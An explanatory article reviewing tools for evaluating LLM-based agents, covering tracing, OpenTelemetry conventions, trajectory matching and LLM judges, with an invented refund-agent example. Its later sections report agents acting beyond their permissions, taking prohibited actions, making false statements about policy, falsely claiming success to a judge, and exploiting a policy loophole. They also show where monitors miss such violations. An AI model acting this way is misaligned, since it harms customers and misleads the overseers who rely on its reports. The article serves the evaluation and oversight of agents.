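# Yehudai and colleagues' review of tools for evaluating AI agents

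## What does the survey count as an evaluation framework, and how do these tools record a run?

An LLM-based agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and reacting to the results. Businesses use agents for work such as answering customers and writing software, and developers need to know whether a new version works better than the last. Various software tools now record what an agent did, help developers score it, and let them compare versions.

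Asaf Yehudai, of IBM Research and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and seven co-authors reviewed tools for evaluating AI agents as part of a broader survey of agent evaluation. Four of the co-authors listed IBM Research as their affiliation, and the other three, Alan Li, Yilun Zhao and Arman Cohan, listed Yale. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues' *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (2025) appeared as a preprint in March 2025. A much revised version, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues' *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (2026), was published in July 2026 in the Findings volume of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

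Both versions are mostly about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare agents. The review of developers' software is section 5 of the preprint and section 6 of the published paper, where it fills less than two of the nine pages of main text. The authors acknowledge this brevity in their limitations, where they refer anyone who needs a full account of a particular tool to the primary sources. The 2026 text keeps the preprint's outline and adds a list of things the tools cannot yet do.

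### Why one answer is not enough to check

In an invented example, an agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that the kettle in a $120 order arrived cracked. The agent's language model requests the order record, and a tool fetches it. The model then requests a $30 refund, the price of the kettle, and a second tool pays it. Finally, the model writes a polite message saying the money is on its way.

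The agent could have sent that same message after refunding the whole $120, or without ever calling the payment tool, and anyone who checked only the message would still see a good answer. Older evaluation software suited systems that made a single call to a model. Yehudai and colleagues give OpenAI Evals, from 2023, as their example. They argue that agents created a need for software that can assess multi-step reasoning and tool use.

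A step is a single unit of a run, such as a model call, a tool call or a routing decision, and the sequence of steps is the agent's trajectory. A developer can score the final answer, individual steps or the whole trajectory, and the survey sorts the tools' scoring methods by which of these they evaluate.

### Benchmarks and frameworks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a coding agent real issues from projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and runs tests on the code it writes. Because every agent faces the same tasks, researchers can compare finished systems by their scores. The owner of the refund agent learns little from these scores, since no public benchmark contains the shop's returns policy or order database.

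Yehudai and colleagues use the term "evaluation framework" for software that fits into the development process and runs on cases the developer chooses. The shop's developer might save forty awkward customer messages, run the agent on all of them after every change to its instructions, and compare the scores. After release, the same software keeps recording live runs, and the developer can add the ones that went wrong to the saved cases. A framework differs from a public benchmark more in use than in technology, since a developer could load a public benchmark into the framework as another set of cases.

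The 2026 paper lists eleven products: LangSmith and AgentEvals (both from the company LangChain), Langfuse, Google's Vertex AI evaluation service, Arize AI's evaluation framework, Galileo Agentic Evaluation, Patronus AI, W&B Weave, Databricks Mosaic AI Agent Evaluation, the Botpress Multi-Agent Evaluation System and AutoGen. The preprint lists all of them except W&B Weave. Eight of the eleven also appear in a table of features.

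Yehudai and colleagues treat most of these frameworks as general-purpose, with three exceptions. They describe Databricks Mosaic AI as mostly for retrieval tasks, in which a system fetches documents and answers from them. They describe Botpress and AutoGen as tools for multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide the work or pass it along. Their list includes some tools that are only partly for evaluation. For AutoGen, they cite a paper on AutoGen Studio, a no-code tool for building and debugging multi-agent systems.

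### How a tool records a run

Monitoring and most scoring start from a trace, the stored record of one run, including the inputs, outputs and timing of each model call and tool call. To produce a trace, the developer first instruments the agent's source code, which means adding small pieces of code that report when an operation starts and how it ends.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agents' records and distinguishes two ways of capturing them. Most systems use code inside the agent's own program. This code can be a wrapper, which is a function placed around another function so that every call passes through it, or a callback, which is a function that runs whenever a particular event occurs, such as the end of a tool call. A decorator is a short label in the code that applies a wrapper. A smaller group intercepts traffic from outside,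 for example at the gateway between an agent and its tools. This catches activity that nobody added recording code for, but somebody then has to work out which agent and which step each request belonged to.

The instrumented code produces spans. A span is the record of one operation, with a start and an end, and Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, gives a wrapper for model calls that makes the order of events clear:

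1. Just before the call, the wrapper opens a span and writes down the kind of operation, the provider and the model. These fields go in first because many systems keep only a sample of traces and use the early fields to choose which.
2. The call goes out to the provider.
3. When the response arrives, the wrapper adds the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words by which providers bill. If the call fails, it adds the error instead.
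4. In either case it closes the span.

A span also carries an identifier for the run and another for the span's parent, the operation that started it. The software can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, with the whole task at the top and the individual calls nested beneath it. Here is how the refund run might look. The numbers are invented, and the span names follow the pattern in *Manual instrumentation*, a guide from the vendor Axiom.

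| Span | Parent | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent refund_helper | none | 0.0 | 7.4 | | |
| chat example-model | invoke_agent | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1,200 | 60 |
| execute_tool look_up_order | invoke_agent | 1.6 | 0.4 | | |
| chat example-model | invoke_agent | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1,450 | 50 |
| execute_tool issue_refund | invoke_agent | 3.5 | 1.9 | | |
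| chat example-model | invoke_agent | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1,600 | 90 |

Latency is the duration of the top span, 7.4 seconds. The three model calls took 5.1 seconds and the two tools took 2.3. A developer who wanted a faster agent might start with the payment tool, which took almost as long as the slowest model call.

The software calculates cost by adding up the tokens and applying a price list. The run used 4,250 input tokens and 200 output tokens. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, it would cost $0.0085 + $0.0020 = $0.0105. Each call sends the model the conversation so far, so the input grows from call to call, and the cost of a long run can rise faster than its number of steps.

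Yehudai and colleagues list completion rate, latency and execution speed among the metrics that these platforms monitor. Some platforms also monitor throughput and memory use. A completion rate requires many traces and a rule for what counts as complete. For example, if 940 of 1,000 runs end without an error, and the rule counts every error-free run as complete, the completion rate is 94 per cent.

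Careless instrumentation makes these calculations misleading. A provider that is short of capacity may refuse a call, and the client software then tries again. Holloran warns that if the span covers only the successful attempt, the record shows one fast call, however long the user waited. When a reply arrives in pieces, the user notices the wait for the first piece, which the total duration doesn't show.

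### OpenTelemetry and the shared format

If every product had its own format for spans, a developer who wanted to change products would have to instrument the agent again. OpenTelemetry exists to prevent this. It is an open-source, vendor-neutral standard, with accompanying software, for collecting traces, logs and metrics from all kinds of programs. It began in 2019, when two overlapping projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the industry body that hosts OpenTelemetry, gave it "graduated" status in May 2026, which marks it as a mature project. By then it had more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026).

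Yehudai and colleagues name Langfuse and Google Vertex AI among the evaluation products that use it. Model providers have begun to supply the data themselves. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added a public beta in October 2026 that lets developers send traces of Claude-based agents to the monitoring tools they already have.

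Besides a common format for moving data, the tools need shared names for what they record. OpenTelemetry publishes standard names and definitions, called semantic conventions. For example, a web request should look the same in the record whichever library or programming language produced it (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The conventions for generative AI cover model calls, tool calls and whole agent runs.

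These AI conventions are not yet stable. Traces, logs and metrics are generally available, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion document on agent spans both have the status "Development". According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field that identifies the provider, version 1.40 added fields for cached tokens, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions into their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). On 4 December Holloran found everything in it still in Development, and advised developers to pin the version they use and to avoid building dashboards that they cannot rename.

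Tools can use the same name for a field and still record different things in it. Providers keep recently used text in a cache and charge less for reading it again. Suppose that 1,200 of the 1,450 input tokens in the refund agent's second model call came from the cache. Holloran explains that OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count, which would be 1,450, while Anthropic leaves them out, for a count of 250. A tool that copies both numbers into the same field makes Anthropic look far cheaper than OpenAI for identical work. The convention is to record the full 1,450 and list the 1,200 cached tokens separately, so somebody has to convert Anthropic's figures first. Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that giving agents' records a uniform structure does not make their contents equivalent.

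Each new agent-building framework also takes work to instrument. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes finding places to attach the instrumentation code, matching the framework's operations to the standard names, testing the result and keeping it up to date. The project has been trying out a team of AI agents for much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Coding agents also emit large amounts of telemetry, which CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) calls "a wall of text", expensive to store and hard to make sense of.

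### Why a trace is not yet an evaluation

Perfect traces would show a developer what the agent did, how long it took and what it cost, but not necessarily whether it did the right thing. Imoh (2026) points out in *What Is AI Observability?* that an AI feature can give wrong answers while every service behind it reports success and the dashboards look healthy. If the refund agent pays out $120 instead of $30, all the spans in the table above can look the same as they would for a correct refund, and the run still counts towards the 94 per cent.

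To catch the error, someone has to compare the refund with the price of the kettle, but the refund amount may not be in the record. Holloran notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions leave the text of prompts and replies and the arguments of tool calls out of the trace unless the developer turns them on. There are good reasons for this default. Prompts contain personal data and can exceed the size limits of storage systems, and a tracing vendor may control access less strictly than the company does for its own database. But a trace that follows the default gives a human or automated grader almost nothing to evaluate.

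Even with text recording switched on, logs can have gaps. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep the agent's stated reasons or the permissions under which it acted. A reviewer could then see that the agent refunded $120 but not whether the shop had authorised it to do so. Since version 1.38, OpenTelemetry's AI conventions have included a standard event for recording an evaluation's verdict, but a person or a program still has to reach that verdict.

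### Gym-like environments

All the products discussed so far record an agent in whatever setting it runs in. Yehudai and colleagues add a second category, Gym-like environments, which supply the setting. They drew the contrast more sharply in the preprint than in the 2026 text, writing that the frameworks mostly assess behaviour "passively in real-world scenarios", whereas evaluation often needs a controlled, interactive simulation.

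The name comes from OpenAI Gym, a 2016 toolkit for reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward. The environment presents an observation, the agent chooses an action, and the environment changes in response and returns a new observation with a score. This repeats until the task ends. The tester can then reset the environment and start another agent from the same point.

Unlike a stored trace, such a simulation can show what would have followed from a different action. Elsewhere in the 2026 paper, the authors make this point about benchmarks that ask an agent to predict the next action from a saved record. A wrong prediction has no consequences in these benchmarks, so they don't show how errors compound. In a simulated shop, an agent that refunded the wrong order would next have to deal with the resulting balance, and perhaps with a second complaint.

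Yehudai and colleagues cite three Gym-like environments: BrowserGym for agents that use websites, SWE-Gym for software engineering, and MLGym for AI research, with 13 tasks that run from forming hypotheses to analysing experiments. This category fits awkwardly with their definition of a framework. They distinguish frameworks from benchmarks because frameworks do not supply standard test data, yet they value Gym-like environments partly because these allow standardised evaluation across benchmarks. They also list MLGym twice, once among the benchmarks for scientific agents and once among the Gym-like environments. None of the three would suit the refund agent unchanged, so its developer could borrow the method but would still have to build the shop environment.

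## Should an agent be scored on its answer, its steps or its whole path?

A developer with a complete trace still has to decide whether to grade the agent's answer, its individual steps or its whole path. Yehudai and colleagues call these final-response evaluation, stepwise evaluation and trajectory-based assessment.

### Scoring the answer

Frameworks often score an agent's final response with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another system's output. The judge applies criteria such as politeness or faithfulness, and most platforms let developers add their own. Yehudai and colleagues consider this method fast, cheap and easy to automate. They think it suits large-scale monitoring and regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

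A score based only on the final answer doesn't show why an agent failed. If a customer gets the wrong refund, the developer can't tell from the score whether the agent fetched the wrong order or misread the price. An agent can also score well despite making forty tool calls when four would have been enough.

The refund agent's message can be false, so a grader should also check the payment record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the final state of the environment the "outcome", as distinct from what the agent writes. Grading the outcome is a stricter test, but it still doesn't check the steps the agent took.

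### Scoring each step

Most frameworks also let developers score individual steps, which helps them find where a run went wrong. A judge or a small classifier rates each step for qualities such as correctness or relevance. For tool calls, the software can also check whether the agent chose a suitable tool, filled in its parameters properly and got a usable result.

Yehudai and colleagues object that this assesses each action in isolation. Suppose the refund agent looks up the wrong order, for a $45 toaster, and then refunds $45. A grader given only the order record and the payment would find nothing wrong with the refund.

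They present action advancement, a metric from the vendor Galileo, as a way to address this gap. They say it measures whether each step moves towards a user-defined goal, and Galileo (2025) described it in almost the same words. Galileo's current documentation, *Action Advancement*, describes a coarser measure. An agent advances a goal when it gives at least a partial answer, asks for information it needs, or confirms that it has completed a requested action. Its reply must also be accurate, relevant and consistent with the tool outputs. The software asks a language model several times whether the agent met these criteria, and the metric is true if the agent advanced at least one of the user's goals.

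Galileo's *Agentic Metrics* lists this as a metric for a whole trace, whereas the company's tool-error metric applies to a single tool call. A developer who got a result of "false" would know that the run made no progress, but not which step was at fault. The metric also measures progress toward the user's goal, so if the customer wants $30 and the agent pays it without looking at the shop's returns policy, the run appears to meet Galileo's definition.

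### Comparing the path with a reference

Trajectory-based assessment can catch a skipped policy check if the grader has been told to expect one. Reference-based methods compare the agent's sequence of actions with one the developer wrote in advance. Reference-free methods ask an LLM judge whether the whole sequence was coherent, efficient or directed at the goal, which is flexible but less reliable.

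Yehudai and colleagues list exact, partial, unordered and subset matching. The definitions in Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* and LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* broadly confirm the list, but the two companies divide up the possibilities differently:

| What the agent must do to pass | Name in Vertex AI | Name in AgentEvals |
|---|---|---|
| Make the expected calls in the expected order, with no extras | exact match | strict |
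| Make all the expected calls in order; extras allowed | in-order match | |
| Make all the expected calls in any order; extras allowed | any-order match | superset |
| Make the expected calls in any order, with no extras | | unordered |
| Make no calls outside the reference; omissions allowed | | subset |

Neither product has a mode called "partial", but LangChain's *AgentEvals* documentation uses the word for subset and superset together. An agent that makes one extra call passes in "any-order" mode and fails in "unordered" mode, though the two names sound interchangeable.

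By default, AgentEvals treats two tool calls as equal only if they have the same arguments, so a $120 refund would not match a reference refund of $30. Developers can relax this for particular tools, for example to ignore capitalization in city names. Strict mode does not compare the wording of messages, so an agent could match the reference and still tell the customer the wrong amount.

Google Cloud also offers two scores between 0 and 1:

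- Precision is the number of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, divided by the number of calls the agent made.
- Recall is the number of reference calls that the agent also made, divided by the number of calls in the reference.

### Four refunds, scored

Suppose the refund agent's developer has written the reference path find_order, check_policy, issue_refund, notify. In four invented runs, the agent refunds the correct $30 and sends an accurate message:

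- **Skipped check:** find_order, issue_refund, notify
- **Swapped steps:** check_policy, find_order, issue_refund, notify
- **Extra lookup:** find_order, check_policy, get_delivery_date, issue_refund, notify
- **Other tool:** search_by_email, check_policy, issue_refund, notify

The shop requires a policy check before every refund, so only the run that skipped it broke a rule. The policy is the same for all orders, and it doesn't matter whether the agent reads it before or after finding this one. If the arguments match wherever the tools do, the scores are:

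| Run | Final response | Exact / strict | In-order | Any-order / superset | Unordered | Subset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped check | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Swapped steps | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Extra lookup | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| Other tool | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 3/4 | 3/4 |

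None of these scores separates the bad run from the three good ones. Final-response evaluation passes all four runs, and exact matching fails them all. Subset matching does worst, since it passes the run that skipped the policy check and fails two that did the check. Precision also gives the run that skipped the check a perfect score. Recall gives that run 3/4, the same as the harmless run that found the order with another tool.

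Any-order matching makes only one mistake here, when it rejects the other tool. But it would also pass an agent that paid the refund before looking up the policy, with 4/4 on both precision and recall. LangChain's guide recommends strict mode when a policy lookup has to come before an authorisation. Confusingly, the AgentEvals documentation illustrates unordered mode, which doesn't check the order of calls, with an agent that looks up company policy before authorising money for a pizza party.

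Yehudai and colleagues object to reference-based methods mainly because a task usually has several valid paths and writing the references by hand is often infeasible. In this small task, the agent can find the order in two ways and arrange the first two steps in two acceptable ways, which makes four paths. Adding one harmless lookup at any of five positions gives another 4 × 5 = 20, for a total of 24. A developer would have to write out all 24 for exact matching, but only four for in-order matching and two for any-order matching. The objection is therefore strongest against exact matching. However, the looser modes accept more bad runs, and in a long task even they could require more references than anyone would want to write.

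AgentEvals also has a variant for agents built as graphs, with a node for each part of the program. Yehudai and colleagues write that it checks whether the agent visited the expected nodes and transitions, without requiring a match to a flat sequence of tool calls. They are right about tool calls, but the package's strict matching for graphs still requires an exact sequence of nodes.

How much this helps depends on the graph. In LangChain's example, one node holds the model and another holds the tools. If the refund agent had that design and called one tool at a time, it would alternate between the two nodes. The run with swapped steps and the run that used the other tool would then match the reference exactly, as the developer wants. The run that skipped the policy check would fail because it visited the tools node one time too few, but the run with the extra lookup would also fail because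 it visited that node one time too many. An agent that replaced the policy check with an irrelevant call would pass.

Reference paths work best when only one procedure is acceptable. *Evaluation Criteria*, from the documentation of Google's Agent Development Kit, recommends path matching for fixed workflows and for tasks in which a small change in order or parameters could change the result. It also recommends path matching for regression tests, where a failed match is useful even if the new path is fine, because it shows the developer that the agent's behaviour has changed.

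### The case for grading outcomes

Anthropic's engineers found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls was too rigid, because agents regularly came up with valid approaches that the test designers had not expected. They conclude that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises developers of coding agents against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, and suggests "fuzzier, outcome-based checks". Its example is an LLM judge that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem successfully and safely, so the grader still has to look at the steps.

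Anthropic uses a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, to show that capable agents can find solutions a test didn't anticipate. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. τ²-bench already grades mainly by the final state of the database, so the example is limited support for grading outcomes. It suggests that an expected outcome, like an expected path, can be too narrow. The airline might also disagree that using the loophole was an improvement.

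Anthropic's position allows some grading of steps. Its example test for a refund agent checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, but also that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, so an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund should score higher than one that fails immediately. To award that credit, the grader has to examine the steps before the final result.

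### Right results, broken rules

Several studies from 2026 suggest that developers who grade only outcomes would miss a lot. The clearest evidence comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), which tested 14 models as patient advocates. Each agent had to get a patient the care a clinician had recommended, for instance by working out which insurer would pay for a walker and then ordering it. The researchers built 47 simulations from real cases and ran each model three times on each, for a total of 1,974 runs.

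As the agent took each action, the simulation software checked whether the agent had the necessary permission, whether it had evidence for the facts it was using, and whether the action was prohibited. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of them (28 per cent). Of those 254 runs, 164 involved a missing permission and 88 a prohibited action, with some overlap.

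Grading only outcomes would also have distorted the comparison between models. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6 per cent of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0 per cent, but each passed every check in 52.5 per cent. No LLM judge helped grade the runs, but a language model translated the agents' written requests into actions in the simulation, which may have introduced some errors.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for customer service in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Seven models attempted 120 tasks each and achieved the right outcome in 582 of 840 runs, but 466 of those 582, or 80 per cent, failed the checks on procedure. In one example, two agents file the same dispute over a bank transaction, but only one gives the customer a legally required notice.

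Most of these failures rest on the opinion of an LLM judge, which alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs. Fixed rules, such as those on the order of events, rejected the other 137. That is 24 per cent of the runs with the right outcome, close to the result in BABA-Bench. Pass rates also depend heavily on which rules are chosen. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 could submit cases itself, and only 0.83 per cent of its runs passed every check. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks specific to direct submission and rescored the same runs, the figure rose to 18.33 per cent.

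Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied six further checks to runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with GPT-5 as the judge. They found violations in 27 to 78 per cent of the successful runs, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68 per cent of the time against 61. When a success also had to pass all six checks, Mistral-Large-3's rate fell to 16 per cent and Kimi-K2-Thinking's to 27.

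Many of these violations concerned what the agents told the customer. Depending on the model, 24 to 35 per cent of errors in the airline tasks were actions that broke policy, and 26 to 48 per cent were false statements about the policy. Comparing tool calls would not detect a false statement, and it could also miss an improper action. If the refund agent looks up the policy, learns that the policy requires a photograph of the cracked kettle, and pays without asking for one, its tool calls would still match the reference path.

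A violation can also be trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had received a perfect score on τ²-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83 per cent). A common violation in the wider set of runs was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade but which doesn't necessarily change the result. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, which disqualifies a run for any violation, however minor.

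The 28 per cent figure from BABA-Bench is probably the best guide to how much an outcome check can miss, because it depends least on a judge's opinion and the rules cover matters such as consent and evidence. The figure comes from demanding work, and an agent with fewer rules to follow would have fewer chances to break one. But for an agent that handles money or private records, grading only the outcome seems too lenient.

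### Rules instead of paths

None of this evidence favours a return to exact matching. Writing a reference path is sometimes feasible, at least in a simulated world. Vasudevan and colleagues' software finds at least one safe route through each simulation before accepting the simulation into the benchmark, but they don't grade agents by their similarity to that route. An agent may take any route that reaches the required outcomes, has the necessary permissions and evidence, and avoids the prohibited actions. Yu and colleagues similarly use ordering rules, for example that the customer must confirm a draft before anyone submits it.

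The refund agent's developer could do the same with a single rule that check_policy must come before issue_refund. Together with a check on the outcome, this rule rejects the run that skipped the policy check and passes the other three. It also accepts all 24 valid paths, so nobody has to list them.

This kind of rule fits poorly into Yehudai and colleagues' classification of trajectory methods, which either compare the agent's path with an expected one or use an LLM judge that doesn't need one. Still, they want future benchmarks to penalise agents that succeed through forbidden actions, and they note that most frameworks have no built-in way to check policy compliance.

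Developers can add some of that support themselves. Google Cloud's documentation includes a short custom function that calculates what share of the required tools an agent used, and checking their order would not take much more code. That check would need only the names and sequence of the tool calls, which a trace can include even when text recording is off. But to check whether the agent obeyed the policy it looked up, a grader has to read the policy and compare it with what the agent did.

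## How far can a language model be trusted to grade an agent?

Someone who knew the shop's returns policy could read the refund agent's trace and tell within minutes whether the payment was proper. Nobody has time to check every run of a heavily used agent this way, so developers use LLM judges for much of the work.

The judge's prompt usually contains the customer's request, some or all of the run, and the criteria, such as that the refund must match the price of the damaged item. The model is instructed to write a short justification and then a score. The software stores the score with the trace and converts it to a pass or a fail if the developer has set a pass mark.

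Yehudai and colleagues find that evaluation tools use language models to judge an agent's answers, its individual steps and its whole sequence of steps. Databricks and Patronus AI supply their own judge models, and Arize's Phoenix has separate templates for routing, planning, retrieval and reflection steps.

A judge can only assess what the prompt contains. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A small judge model that received only the request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76 per cent of the faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When Mohammadi told the model to check each step, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply. Of four invented promises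 that Mohammadi inserted, it caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts.

### Two trade-offs

Yehudai and colleagues describe a trade-off between flexibility and reliability in judging without a reference. They also describe one between breadth and precision, since general-purpose judges cover more kinds of problem than task-specific judges but are less precise. They give no measurements for either trade-off.

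*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rules with expert labels for 1,302 runs by agents that use websites. The rules mostly check for an expected result. Precision is the share of the runs a grader passed that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that it passed. The rules had a precision of 83.8 per cent but a recall of only 55.9 per cent. One agent failed under the rules because it answered in a full sentence when the expected answer was only the words "Acadia National Park". The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8 per cent and a recall of 83.1 per cent.

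Some of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's own account. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the run.

Newer judges seem to be stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested more recent models on AgentRewardBench, without screenshots and with the agents' reasoning cut short, and found precision of 77 to 89 per cent and recall of 35 to 65 per cent. These judges are more like the old rules in that their passes are more reliable, but they reject many good runs. They were good at detecting when an agent was repeating the same actions, but poor at detecting unwanted side effects, such as an agent buying something the user hadn't asked for.

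The evidence on general and task-specific judges is thinner. In *CLEAR*, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) compared the two on systems that answer questions from documents. Task-specific criteria exposed unsupported claims that the general prompt missed, while the general prompt found problems the criteria didn't cover, such as answers that broke off abruptly. This fits the survey's description, but the paper compares examples and gives no error rates. The refund agent's developer would probably want both kinds of judge, though running both would cost more.

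### From single runs to recurring problems

Yehudai and colleagues complain that current tools don't account for the cost of judging, which grows quickly when an expensive model reads many traces. They also say the tools help developers understand a single run much better than many runs together, so it is hard to find out why an agent keeps failing.

Three of the survey's authors have since built a tool for the second problem. Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), in *Agentic CLEAR*, extend the earlier CLEAR software from single responses to agents. The new version works as follows:

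1. A judge reads the input and output of each model call and writes a critique and a score.
2. The judge reads the whole run and does the same.
3. Using only the task description, the judge writes a rubric, a list of things the agent must do to complete the task. It then checks the run against this list.
4. After doing this for every run, the software groups the critiques into recurring issues. It makes one list for the whole system and one for each of its components, and links each issue to the runs in which it occurred.

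One test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The list of problems for the whole system included agents going to checkout with the wrong items in the basket. The list for the component that divides up tasks included subtasks in an illogical order. A developer with both lists would know what was going wrong for users and have somewhere to start looking for the cause.

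This doesn't make judging cheaper. The refund agent makes three model calls per run. Agentic CLEAR would need six to grade that run (three for the steps, one for the whole run and two for the rubric). In the original CLEAR, grouping the critiques with a language model took about two more calls per critique. At five critiques per run, analysing 1,000 refunds could take 16,000 calls, with 6,000 for judging and 10,000 for grouping. Developers can reduce the number by switching off some of the levels.

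*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), a rival tool from the company Scale AI, uses one group of agents to read a sample of traces and propose explanations, and another to test each explanation on every trace. A report cost about $44 on average on two benchmarks, and about $174 on a third with much longer runs. Using a cheaper open-weight model, GLM-5.3 Flash, cut the cost to between $8 and $19.

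Manglik and colleagues also tested whether such reports help. Six engineers used one of their reports to improve a spreadsheet agent, and its pass rate rose from 27.0 to 57.4 per cent. Six others used a report from a simpler system, and their agent reached 43.2 per cent. On a harder benchmark, the two groups' results differed by only about two percentage points. No group worked without a report, so the 30-point gain includes whatever the engineers would have fixed anyway, which may be most of it. In a separate automated test on spreadsheets, a coding agent with no report and no traces raised the pass rate from just over 40 per cent to 78, while one with the reports reached 84.

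### How well do the scores predict success?

Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer tested their own tool on existing traces from four benchmarks, covering seven combinations of benchmark, agent and model. The benchmarks were AppWorld, GAIA (a set of research questions), a 50-task subset of SWE-bench, and 50 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family. The judges were GPT-5 and OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

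They evaluated the scores using AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three successful refunds score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The successful run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. AUC measures only the ranking, so a judge can have a high AUC even if its scores are all far too high.

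In the table, "steps" is the average of the step scores, "run" is the score for the whole run, and "rubric" is the share of the rubric that the agent fulfilled.

| Benchmark, agent and model | Runs | GPT-5: steps | GPT-5: run | GPT-5: rubric | OSS-120B: steps | OSS-120B: run | OSS-120B: rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, CUGA, GPT-4o | 417 | 0.823 | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.758 | 0.837 | 0.778 |
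| GAIA, HAL Generalist, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 165 | 0.632 | 0.720 | 0.566 | 0.664 | 0.712 | 0.596 |
| GAIA, HAL Generalist, GPT-4.1 | 165 | 0.742 | 0.848 | 0.597 | 0.707 | 0.839 | 0.560 |
| GAIA, Open Deep Research, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 165 | 0.546 | 0.716 | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.609 | 0.537 |
| GAIA, Open Deep Research, o3 | 117 | 0.706 | 0.819 | 0.736 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.729 |
| SWE-bench, HAL Generalist, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 0.779 | 0.803 | 0.524 | 0.788 | 0.661 | 0.505 |
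| Airline, HAL Generalist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 0.529 | 0.554 | 0.597 | 0.409 | 0.618 | 0.539 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, the score for the whole run predicted success better than the average step score in all seven settings. This supports the survey's objection to scoring steps in isolation, since an average can hide one fatal mistake among many good steps. The pattern was less consistent with OSS-120B, where step scores did much better than the whole-run score on SWE-bench (0.788 against 0.661) and slightly better in one GAIA setting.

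The AUC varied more with the task than with the judge. GPT-5's score for the whole run ranged from 0.890 on AppWorld to 0.554 on the airline tasks, where it was little better than guessing. The paper gives no margins of error, and 50 runs is a small sample. Even if half of the airline runs succeeded, an AUC near 0.55 would be uncertain by about 0.16 in either direction. OSS-120B's 0.409 is therefore weak evidence that its step scores were worse than chance, and the SWE-bench result could also be partly luck.

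### Rubrics that reward the wrong thing

Rubric scores did well on AppWorld but were close to chance on SWE-bench. The rubrics had a more basic problem on the airline tasks, in many of which the customer asks for something the policy forbids and the agent should refuse. The judge wrote the rubrics from the request alone, so they rewarded agents for doing what the customer wanted.

The same could happen to the refund agent. If a customer demands $120 for one cracked kettle, a rubric based on the message might require the agent to find the order, pay $120 and confirm the payment. An agent that correctly refunded only $30 would fail the most important item, and one that paid $120 would get a perfect score. Giving the judge the returns policy before it writes the rubric would be an obvious improvement.

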